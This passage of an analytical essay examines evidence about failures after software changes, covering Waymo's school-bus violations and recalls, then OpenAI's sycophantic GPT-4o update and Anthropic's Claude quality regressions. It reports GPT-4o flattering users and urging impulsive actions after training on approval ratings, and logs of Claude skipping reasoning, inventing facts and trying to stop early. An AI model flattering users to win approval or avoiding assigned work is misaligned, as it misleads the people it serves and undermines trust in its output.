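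Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in deployment, rather than rising risk, accounts for the number of incidents. They may be right, but the data are too limited to establish it, and press reports are a poor basis for calculating an incident rate. The press-based series never has more than four incidents in a month, while California's mandatory reports reach 22, and the two are only weakly correlated (0.12). The full series also includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under a human driver's supervision, which should not count toward a rate per driverless mile in California.

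When the researchers then read the Californian cases individually, they assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, and that the number of incidents therefore depends largely on miles driven. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, is a counterexample. In 2025 it concluded that one of its software releases had caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

### Comparing two rates with few events

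Suppose a fleet has 4 crashes in 10 million miles and then, after an update, 12 in 20 million. The rate has risen by half, from 0.4 to 0.6 per million miles. To see how easily chance could produce this, take the total of 16 crashes as given and ask how they would divide between the two periods if the rate had never changed. Two thirds of the miles belong to the second period, so each crash would have a two-in-three chance of falling there. The chance that 12 or more would do so is

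P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(16, k) × (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(16−k), summed over k from 12 to 16

where C(16, k) is the number of ways to choose k crashes out of 16. The sum is 0.34. A fleet with a constant rate would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three, so the figures give little reason to blame the update.

They give little reason to clear it either. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate runs from a fall of about half to a sixfold rise. If the rate hadn't changed, the probability of seeing at least a given number of the 16 crashes in the second period would drop below the customary 5% only at 15 crashes, which would mean a more than sevenfold rise in the rate. With ten times as many crashes and miles, the same 50% rise would be hard to put down to chance, since the probability of 120 or more of the 160 crashes falling in the second period would be below 2%.

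The probability that the rate stayed the same also depends on what investigators know about the update, so the 0.34 does not measure it. The test assumes that the miles in both periods are equally risky, that reporting is constant, and that nobody chose the dividing date after looking at the crashes. It also assumes that crashes are independent, which is its least reliable assumption for a driverless fleet. Every car runs the same program, so one faulty release can cause several crashes in a week, and those crashes provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

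### Waymo's cars and human drivers

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the fleet had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025. That is enough to compare common injuries but not deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of driving that far without one.

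Comparing Waymo's taxis with human drivers is open to several objections. The taxis work in particular cities, so the human figures have to come from similar roads, hours and weather. A driverless car's sensors record nearly everything, but police records leave out many of the minor crashes people have, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

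Waymo's crash rate also depends on which roads its cars use. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo stopped driving on US freeways in November 2026, after its cars had entered construction zones and California had barred them from its freeways. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so Waymo's overall rate may rise even if its software stays the same.

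Waymo has compared one crash with a stricter human standard, a fully attentive driver. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. But the comparison assumes that the human was already driving at the same speed as the car when the child came into view. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school with children and a crossing guard in the street. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones, including their speed.

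A crash rate also cannot register a car that breaks a safety rule without hitting anyone, which is what happened around the school buses.

### The first violations

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off, and other states have similar rules. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single press report. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened, whereas companies usually cite their mileage to show that incidents are rare.

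The Austin Independent School District had been filming such incidents with cameras on its buses. Its lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates them from 19 August, the first day of school, to 14 November.

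The start of the school year is enough to explain why violations began in August, without assuming a defect. Few school buses run in the summer, so Waymo cars would have met stopped buses far more often from the first day of term, and violations would have jumped even if the cars had always behaved the same way. An increase in Waymo's service in the city would have added more violations. Exposure should be measured by the number of encounters with stopped school buses rather than by miles driven, because taxis drive all summer.

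In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for that number for every vehicle, along with the date of each incident, the date of the report, and the exact software version the car was running. Waymo's chief safety officer has publicly given only a rough figure. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he says that the cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States" and do so better than human drivers.

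Austin's camera data can be used to work out what that claim would require. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the district's contractor screens the footage and its police decide whether to issue a ticket. Human and driverless cars should therefore have about the same chance of being caught. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, which is about 195 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week were about 0.8% of these. Its cars broke the rule less often than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

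### The release that Waymo blamed

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road. The feature had long operated without causing this problem, and the new predictions alone would presumably not have caused it either.

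| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 August 2025 | Austin's school year begins |
| 20 August | Date of the software release that Waymo later blamed |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo attributes to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
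| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The December recall was a legal filing about a repair Waymo had already finished, so comparing violations before and after the recall uses the wrong date.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo's explanation does not cover at least seven of them. At least one seems to date from the first week of school, before most cars had the release. Blad also reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, and any from the spring would predate the release. The fault in the recall affects cars that have stopped or are stopping, but an Austin school transport official told School Transportation News that some cars did not stop at all.

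How much the release could have raised the violation rate in Austin depends on when the seven unexplained violations happened. The rates below assume that all 12 of Waymo's citations came from Austin. If all seven happened before mid-September, the rate fell from about 1.8 violations a week before the broad deployment to 1.4 a week after it. If only two of them did, the rate rose from 0.5 to 2 a week. With a constant rate, a split that uneven would have a probability of about 4%, according to the two-rate test.

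### Naming a defect without a rate

NHTSA opened its investigation before it knew how often Waymo's cars passed school buses. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of these incidents, and its safety board considered how often human drivers do the same before deciding on a recall. The recall report gives neither rate, but the case for a defect does not depend on them because investigators had other evidence.

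Drivers can be in crashes that someone else caused, so a number of crashes means little without a comparison. A car that passes a school bus's extended stop arm has broken the rule regardless of what anyone else did, so investigators can start by asking why. Waymo had the car's records and could trace the decision to a particular piece of reasoning in the software.

Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in one is likely to exist in all the cars on the same release, whereas one person passing a school bus reveals little about other drivers. Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the fault. A ticket can deter a person from reoffending, but it doesn't change how Waymo's cars drive until engineers change the software. Violations by all drivers in Austin fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to about 7,000 after the cameras arrived, which the district's transport director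 attributed partly to fewer repeat offenders.

None of the cars in these events had hit anyone, so waiting for an injury rate would also have meant waiting for a car to hit a child. Waymo seems to have applied similar reasoning to later hazards. The chronology in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) begins with one empty car that met an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, and the recall covers the system as it was before Waymo made operational changes that day.

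This reasoning has a limit, because every driving system will occasionally misread a scene. If one error in a million encounters were enough to show a defect, every system would be defective. Whatever the legal test for a vehicle defect requires, engineers need the error rate to decide which faults are urgent, compare the cars with human drivers, and check whether a repair has worked.

### Violations after the fix

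Waymo told Austin on 5 November that software updates were in place. In a letter of 20 November, the district objected that five violations had happened since, and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but the violations do not show that the fix failed. The software version in each of the five cars would show whether it did.

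Later violations are harder to explain away. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district, which took a violation on 1 December as proof that the changes had not solved the problem. By late January 2026 the total for the school year had reached 23 or 24, depending on the source, which means four or five violations since mid-November. Allowing for holidays, that period had about seven weeks of school, so the weekly rate had fallen from 1.5 to between 0.6 and 0.7.

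Waymo blamed the fault for 12 citations, which leaves seven violations in the first 12.6 weeks with other causes. If those causes continued at the same average rate, there should have been about four more violations in the next seven weeks.

| What the fix did | Violations expected in Austin over seven school weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 or 11 |
| Ended only the fault behind the 12 citations | About 4 |
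| Ended all violations | 0 |

Four or five violations happened, which fits the middle row best. The fix may have worked as designed while violations continued for reasons the recall didn't cover. But the evidence is not strong. If the weekly rate had not changed, there would have been a 5% to 9% chance of a fall at least this large. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since Waymo acted after a run of violations. The calculation also assumes that Waymo drove as much in Austin after the fix as before.

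One violation from this period involved a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

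The fix had corrected how the car chose between staying put and clearing the road. It could not have prevented a violation caused by a person's wrong answer to the car's query, so this violation is little evidence of whether Waymo diagnosed its August release correctly. It does show that repairing the release was not enough to make the cars obey the rule. Human error was only part of the cause, because the system had no safeguard to stop one mistaken reply from sending a car past a school bus. NHTSA had already defined the system under investigation to include parts outside the vehicle.

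Testing before a return to normal service might not have found this or other rare failures. If a car fails in one encounter out of 1,000, 100 trial passes have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A trade article in the files of the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour test session for which the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and Waymo brought two cars. Two or three more violations occurred after that session.

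In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Whether this shows that the fix failed depends on how long each period was. About 13 school weeks passed between the release and the end of the repair, and about 35 between the repair and the new query. If NHTSA's count covers all these weeks, the weekly incident rate could have fallen by 60% and most of the incidents would still have come after the fix. If encounters with buses had also doubled as the service grew, the rate per encounter could have fallen by 80%.

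The conclusion is less favourable to Waymo if the incidents stopped early. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If there were no incidents after March either, most of the total came in the roughly 16 school weeks between the fix and the end of March, compared with 13 school weeks before the fix. The weekly rate could then have fallen by no more than about a fifth. But incidents don't always lead to citations, and the first event that Waymo attributed to its August release did not. NHTSA's totals would help to resolve this, but the agency has marked them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the filing.

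If Waymo's statement is accurate, the cars or the way Waymo uses them probably changed again after the winter. At the winter rate, Austin alone would have issued about 12 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between March and the new query, and a drop to none would almost never happen by chance. A second improvement of that size would mean that the November fix had left much of the problem unsolved. As of late November 2026, NHTSA had not decided whether the remedy was adequate. The NTSB had not published a probable cause, having estimated in January that it would need 12 to 14 months.

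## Chatbot updates that went wrong: GPT-4o and Claude

Outsiders cannot count a chatbot's bad answers the way Austin's school district could count Waymo's violations with its own bus cameras. Users see only their own conversations, while the developer holds the update history, test results and traffic figures. Much of the public evidence about failed chatbot updates therefore comes from the companies that shipped them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such episodes.

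### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

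Growth in use cannot explain such a sudden change. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which is too large to multiply over a weekend. OpenAI says people were also asking for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This shift made flattery more dangerous, but it was too gradual to explain what users noticed in April.

The update probably worsened a tendency that GPT-4o already had, since OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time. OpenAI published no measurement of sycophancy before, during or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much worse it became. The deaths that families have since linked to GPT-4o are a separate question, because the older version stayed in service after OpenAI withdrew the update.

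Most of OpenAI's checks before it released the GPT-4o update wrongly suggested that the model was ready. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of test questions to a model, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly reported sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

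The user trial is the most instructive failure because its design was strong. Like a staggered rollout, an A/B test compares users of the old and new versions over the same days. This rules out rival causes, but the test can still mislead if the outcome it measures is badly chosen. OpenAI was tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval should score well on measures of approval. The new behaviour may therefore have shown up in the trial as an improvement.

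### Why the withdrawal did not identify the cause

The update combined several changes, including, according to OpenAI, better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Staff had tested each change separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI withdrew all the changes at once, so the withdrawal implicated the update as a whole but didn't show which changes were responsible.

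In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's update added a signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this could happen and why it is hard to assign blame afterwards. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and an update adds three ingredients that each shift the scores by 0.4 towards the flattering answer. With any one ingredient, the candid answer still leads by 0.6. With all three, it trails by 0.2, and training rewards flattery. Removing any one of the three would put the candid answer back ahead by 0.2.

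Suppose instead that the user ratings favour flattery by 0.9 and the other two ingredients by 0.15 each. Each ingredient still passes when tested alone, and the candid answer still loses by 0.2 when all three are combined. Removing the ratings now solves the problem, but removing only one of the others leaves the candid answer losing by 0.05. Both versions fit everything OpenAI reported, which was that the individual tests looked fine, the bundle caused problems, and withdrawing it helped, but the engineers would need different repairs in each case.

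To find out whether one change or a combination caused the sycophancy, OpenAI would have to train models with some of the changes and not others. Three changes make eight combinations. If OpenAI already had the old model, a model with each single change and the model with all three, it would need to train only the three models with pairs of changes. Ten changes make 1,024 combinations, though leaving out one change at a time would take only ten extra models and would often be enough. Neither of OpenAI's two posts reports such an experiment. The shorter one says OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback, and the longer one calls the theory of combined causes an "early assessment". It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

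The effect of withdrawing the update is also hard to isolate. OpenAI released a new system prompt on Sunday night and restored the old model over the following day, so an improvement on Monday morning could have come from either change. There is still little doubt that the update caused the behaviour. The behaviour appeared within days of the release, OpenAI found a plausible mechanism, and no other candidate fits the timing nearly as well. It is less clear which part of the update was responsible.

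### Claude in 2025: a small fault and a routine change

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that deliver the models to users. One of these bugs shows that timing can be a very misleading guide to the cause of a problem.

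From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of the requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and this unintentionally sent many more short requests to the same machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

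Negative reports spiked on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. An investigator who looked back three days from the spike would have found that change and a deployment from 26 August, but not the routing error, which was already 24 days old. A withdrawal test would have seemed to confirm that the load-balancing change was the cause, because undoing it would have cut misrouting by 95%, from 16% at the peak to about 0.8%. But the routing error would have remained, and another change in traffic could have increased misrouting again.

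The load-balancing change explains the increase in misrouting, which would presumably have stayed near 0.8% without it. But without the routing error, there would have been little or no misrouting to increase. Far more requests were misrouted on 31 August than on 6 August, but a misrouted request was not necessarily more likely to get a bad answer on the later date. The load-balancing change therefore mainly increased exposure to an existing defect. Anthropic deployed a fix to the routing logic on 4 September, and it reached the last of the cloud platforms by 18 September.

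Anthropic did not at first connect the spike with the load-balancing change, and it had understandably found the earlier complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. If a misrouted request were five times as likely as a normal one to draw a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise total complaints by only about 3% (0.8% × 4), too little to stand out from normal weekly variation. Misrouting 16% would raise them by 64%. The defect had been active for more than three weeks before it was likely to show up in a count of complaints.

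The share affected also depends on whether one counts requests or users. At most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Heavy users send many messages, so they are more likely to encounter a rare fault. If misrouting affected 0.8% of messages independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In fact, the routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. This concentrated the bad answers among fewer people, whose experience was much worse, while others noticed nothing. It also explains why users disagreed about whether anything had changed.

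Misrouting was rare on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. If Sonnet 4 itself had deteriorated, customers on those platforms should have noticed too. Comparing complaint rates across platforms would have tested whether it had deteriorated, but Anthropic did not publish them.

### A workaround that hid another bug

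The other two bugs arrived on 25 and 26 August, so by the end of the month any of three bugs could have caused a complaint about Claude. One of the new bugs was easy to recognise because it put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. A misconfiguration occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, and Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September.

The remaining bug was a latent defect. A model writes each token by calculating probabilities for the possible next tokens and picking from the most likely. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and under certain conditions that method returned completely wrong results. Nobody had noticed because the fault was hidden by a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a different problem, in which the most probable token sometimes went missing. In August they rewrote the code and, believing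 they had solved the original problem, removed the workaround, which exposed users to the hidden fault.

Restoring the old code stopped the harm but, as with the first Ariane 5, would have left the fault in place. Anthropic therefore also switched to an exact method and began working with the compiler's engineers on a fix. The fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

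The evidence that this bug affected a model varies by model. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The three cases should not be counted as equally well established, even though engineers applied the same remedy to each.

### Did Anthropic lower quality when demand was high?

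Many users suspected Anthropic of saving money by serving a weaker Claude at busy times. Anthropic denied this in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an interim notice from about a week earlier, in which Anthropic said it never "intentionally" degrades quality for such reasons. Anthropic described two bugs in the interim notice and a third in the postmortem.

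The technical detail supports Anthropic's denial. The company gave dates, affected models and the code involved in the compiler bug, all specific enough to embarrass it if false. It did not publish any measure of quality by hour of the day, so outsiders have to take part of the claim on trust.

Users who thought Claude was worse at busy times could still have been right. The approximate method failed only for certain batch sizes, a batch being a group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size often depends on traffic. If it did here, the quality of answers could have varied with demand without anyone deciding that it should. This would be consistent with the denial, which concerned a deliberate policy.

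### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Complaints returned the following spring, this time mainly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and that cybersecurity professionals had warned that Claude Code was writing dangerously poor code. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three changes.

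| Introduced | Change | Effect on users | Reversed or fixed | Days in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Claude reasoned less before acting unless users changed the setting | 7 April | 34 |
| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared from sessions that had been idle for over an hour | A bug went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive | 10 April | 15 |
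| 16 April | New system-prompt instruction to keep answers short | Worse coding, in combination with other prompt changes | 20 April | 4 |

The changes affected different groups of users on different dates. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, much as in 2025. It also says the changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to call the same models. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models did not cause them.

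The lower effort setting is hard to classify as a defect, because the software did what Anthropic meant it to do. Users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests had found that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much faster answers on most tasks. Anthropic now calls the setting the wrong trade-off, but whether it was a defect depends on how much reasoning users were entitled to expect. The idle-session bug was clearly a defect, because the code was supposed to clear old reasoning once and cleared it repeatedly.

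All three changes were meant to save time or tokens. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied making changes because of a shortage of computing power or to free capacity for Mythos, its more advanced model. The denial is compatible with the postmortem, but many readers probably took it as a broader assurance than it was. Anthropic did choose settings that used less computation per answer, citing users' waiting times and usage limits.

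### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

The idle-session bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code in their daily work. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for over an hour and then resumed. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and two unrelated experiments hindered the search. One was an internal test of how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, including those where staff were testing the public version.

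The staff's good experience was therefore weak evidence about the product. Many employees were using a different version from their customers, and the experiments protected some of the rest from the harmful change. In effect, Anthropic took the lack of complaints from people who had not received the change as a sign that it was harmless. The company has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the version that the public gets.

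The instruction to write short answers had passed several weeks of testing. It set a limit of 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening or editing a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It took effect on 16 April, the same day a new model, Opus 4.7, was released, so comparing complaints before and after that date would have mixed the effects of the two. To separate them, Anthropic's engineers used ablation, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, so the launch of the new model could not be the whole explanation.

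InfoQ (2026) attributes the earlier miss to a set of evaluations that was too narrow. The number of tasks in an evaluation can matter as much as their breadth. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, Claude normally completes 80% of them, and the new prompt lowers that to 77%. Even with identical prompts, a second run would score at least three percentage points lower than the first about 12% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size at the customary 5% significance level, engineers would need about 2,900 tasks for each prompt, or somewhat fewer if they compared results task by task.

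The same arithmetic applies to the drop that Anthropic did find. It has not published the number of tasks or how many evaluations showed no drop. If it ran 20 evaluations of the size in this example, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would show a 3-point drop for both models by luck. Withdrawing the instruction was still sensible, because shorter answers were not worth even a modest risk of worse code. But a 3% drop on one evaluation is weak evidence that the instruction caused what users had noticed.

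### What the session logs measured

Some users published their own explanations before Anthropic did. In early April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes her as saying that her team had mined months of logs and found that the decline started in February. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the affair, credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. He also published it himself, as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with text written by Claude.

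The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Its most informative measure is the number of files Claude read per edit, because an AI agent, like a human programmer, is likely to break something if it changes code without reading the code around it.

| Week beginning | Files read per edit | Changes to Claude Code that week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
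| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking becomes the default |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered; Claude's reasoning starts to be hidden from users |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Idle-session bug introduced |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

Growth in use alone would not lower this ratio, because more work of the same kind should increase reading and editing in proportion. Other measures also worsened. Users interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls at the start and 11.4 times by the end. Laurenzo had good reason to say that Claude was working less carefully on her team's projects.

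The explanation in the analysis was weaker. It tied the decline to the hiding of Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic rolled out between 5 and 12 March, and argued that Claude was thinking less while users could no longer see it. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that the rollout was "a UI-only change", which affected the display but not the reasoning. The logs support him, because reasoning had become shorter before Anthropic hid it and did not become shorter afterwards. From a code stored with each block of reasoning, the analysis estimated a typical length of about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden.

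By Anthropic's account, Laurenzo was right that quality had fallen but wrong about the mechanism. The lower default did make Claude reason less, though, and the idle-session bug discarded reasoning it had already done, so her explanation was partly correct.

The dates also count against Anthropic's explanation. The earliest change on Anthropic's list was made on 4 March, but roughly 70% of the fall in files read per edit had happened before then. The average fell from 5.8 in the first two full weeks of February to 3.0 in the last two, and then to about 1.9 over the final four weeks of the logs. InfoQ says that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with the postmortem, and the kinds of failure do match, but something else must account for most of the decline in these logs.

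The strongest candidate is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. Cherny said it became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. He later examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions all ran at high effort, so the lower default effort could not be responsible. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking gave too little reasoning on some turns and suggested switching it off.

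Five transcripts picked out by a dissatisfied user are not a fair sample, and the turns on which Claude skips reasoning may differ from the others in other ways. After switching adaptive thinking off, one user in the discussion reported a huge improvement and another still got poor answers, but both knew which setting they were using. The postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, either as a cause or as something Anthropic had investigated and ruled out. If it was a cause, Willison's conclusion that the models were not to blame would need some qualification, because the model itself determines how much it reasons.

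The new model may also be a cause. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking together, so their effects can't be separated by date. Anthropic could separate them by running the same tasks on the old and new models, with adaptive thinking on and off. Users could do part of this through Claude Code's settings.

### Weaknesses in the logs

The users' own work changed during these weeks. Vanik's team ran one to three sessions at a time in February and ten or more, across ten projects, in March. About a quarter of the March requests came from agents that other agents had started. This growth came too late to explain the drop in mid-February, but it could account for some of the further decline in March, since different projects need different amounts of reading.

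The baseline contains little data. According to benvanik, Claude had deleted the logs of most of his January work. The published percentages imply only about 1,160 edits between 30 January and 12 February, compared with about 14,400 in the following 23 days. The most striking figure in the analysis, an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March for the same number of prompts, is almost certainly wrong. The analysis lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February, and each prompt normally needs at least one request, so many of that month's requests must be missing.

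A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote the script in response to that behaviour, adding each phrase after a particular incident. If it was not running before 8 March, the earlier zero is not evidence that the behaviour was absent, because nobody was counting it. In the identity for recorded harms, the reporting share would have risen from zero.

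The analysis also claims to have found signs that Claude's reasoning was being rationed when servers were busy. Before Anthropic hid the reasoning, the hour with the most reasoning had 2.6 times as much as the hour with the least. Afterwards the ratio was 8.8. The high figure comes from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50, the ratio is 2.6 again. These logs therefore provide no good evidence against Anthropic's denials about demand.

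### How much of the rise the postmortem explains

For the 2025 routing error, Anthropic published the share of requests affected, the peak share, and the proportion of Claude Code users affected. The 2026 postmortem does not give the number of users affected by each change or the rate of complaints before, during and after. Even outsiders who accept that all three problems were real cannot check how much of the rise in complaints those problems caused.

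The idle-session bug shows how widely estimates of a defect's effect can vary. Suppose the bug made a session four times as likely to produce a complaint. Total complaints would rise by 15% if people resumed 5% of sessions after an hour's break, and by 120% if they resumed 40%. The postmortem is consistent with both. Outsiders also can't adjust for growth in use or for changes in the kind of work people were doing, although Fortune quotes Anthropic's head of growth as saying that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its subscription plans.

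The same gap affects another complaint, that subscribers were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the idle-session bug was responsible, because it made Claude Code reprocess earlier input instead of reusing stored copies. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes an earlier possible cause. An analysis of 119,866 requests found that from 6 March Anthropic began keeping most of these copies for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer argued that this was cheaper overall. Daily counts of people reaching their limits would help show whether the problem began closer to 6 March or 26 March.

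Anthropic could also learn a good deal from complaints made between 10 and 16 April, after it had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third. If complaints per session returned to their February level that week, the changes on its list probably explain most of the rise. If complaints stayed high, something else was probably wrong, though late reports, press coverage and users who had not yet installed the fix would all make the result less clear. Vanik's logs don't cover this period because they end on 1 April, six days before the first reversal. Another month of the same measurements would have let outsiders run this withdrawal test without relying on Anthropic's figures.

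## ChatGPT and suicide: growth in use, model changes and individual deaths

Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's role in a suicide is harder to establish than whether a chatbot wrote a faulty program, which anyone with the logs and the code can check. A suicide usually has several causes, and logs record only some of them. ChatGPT also has so many users that many would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect on any of them.

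### The deaths to expect without any effect

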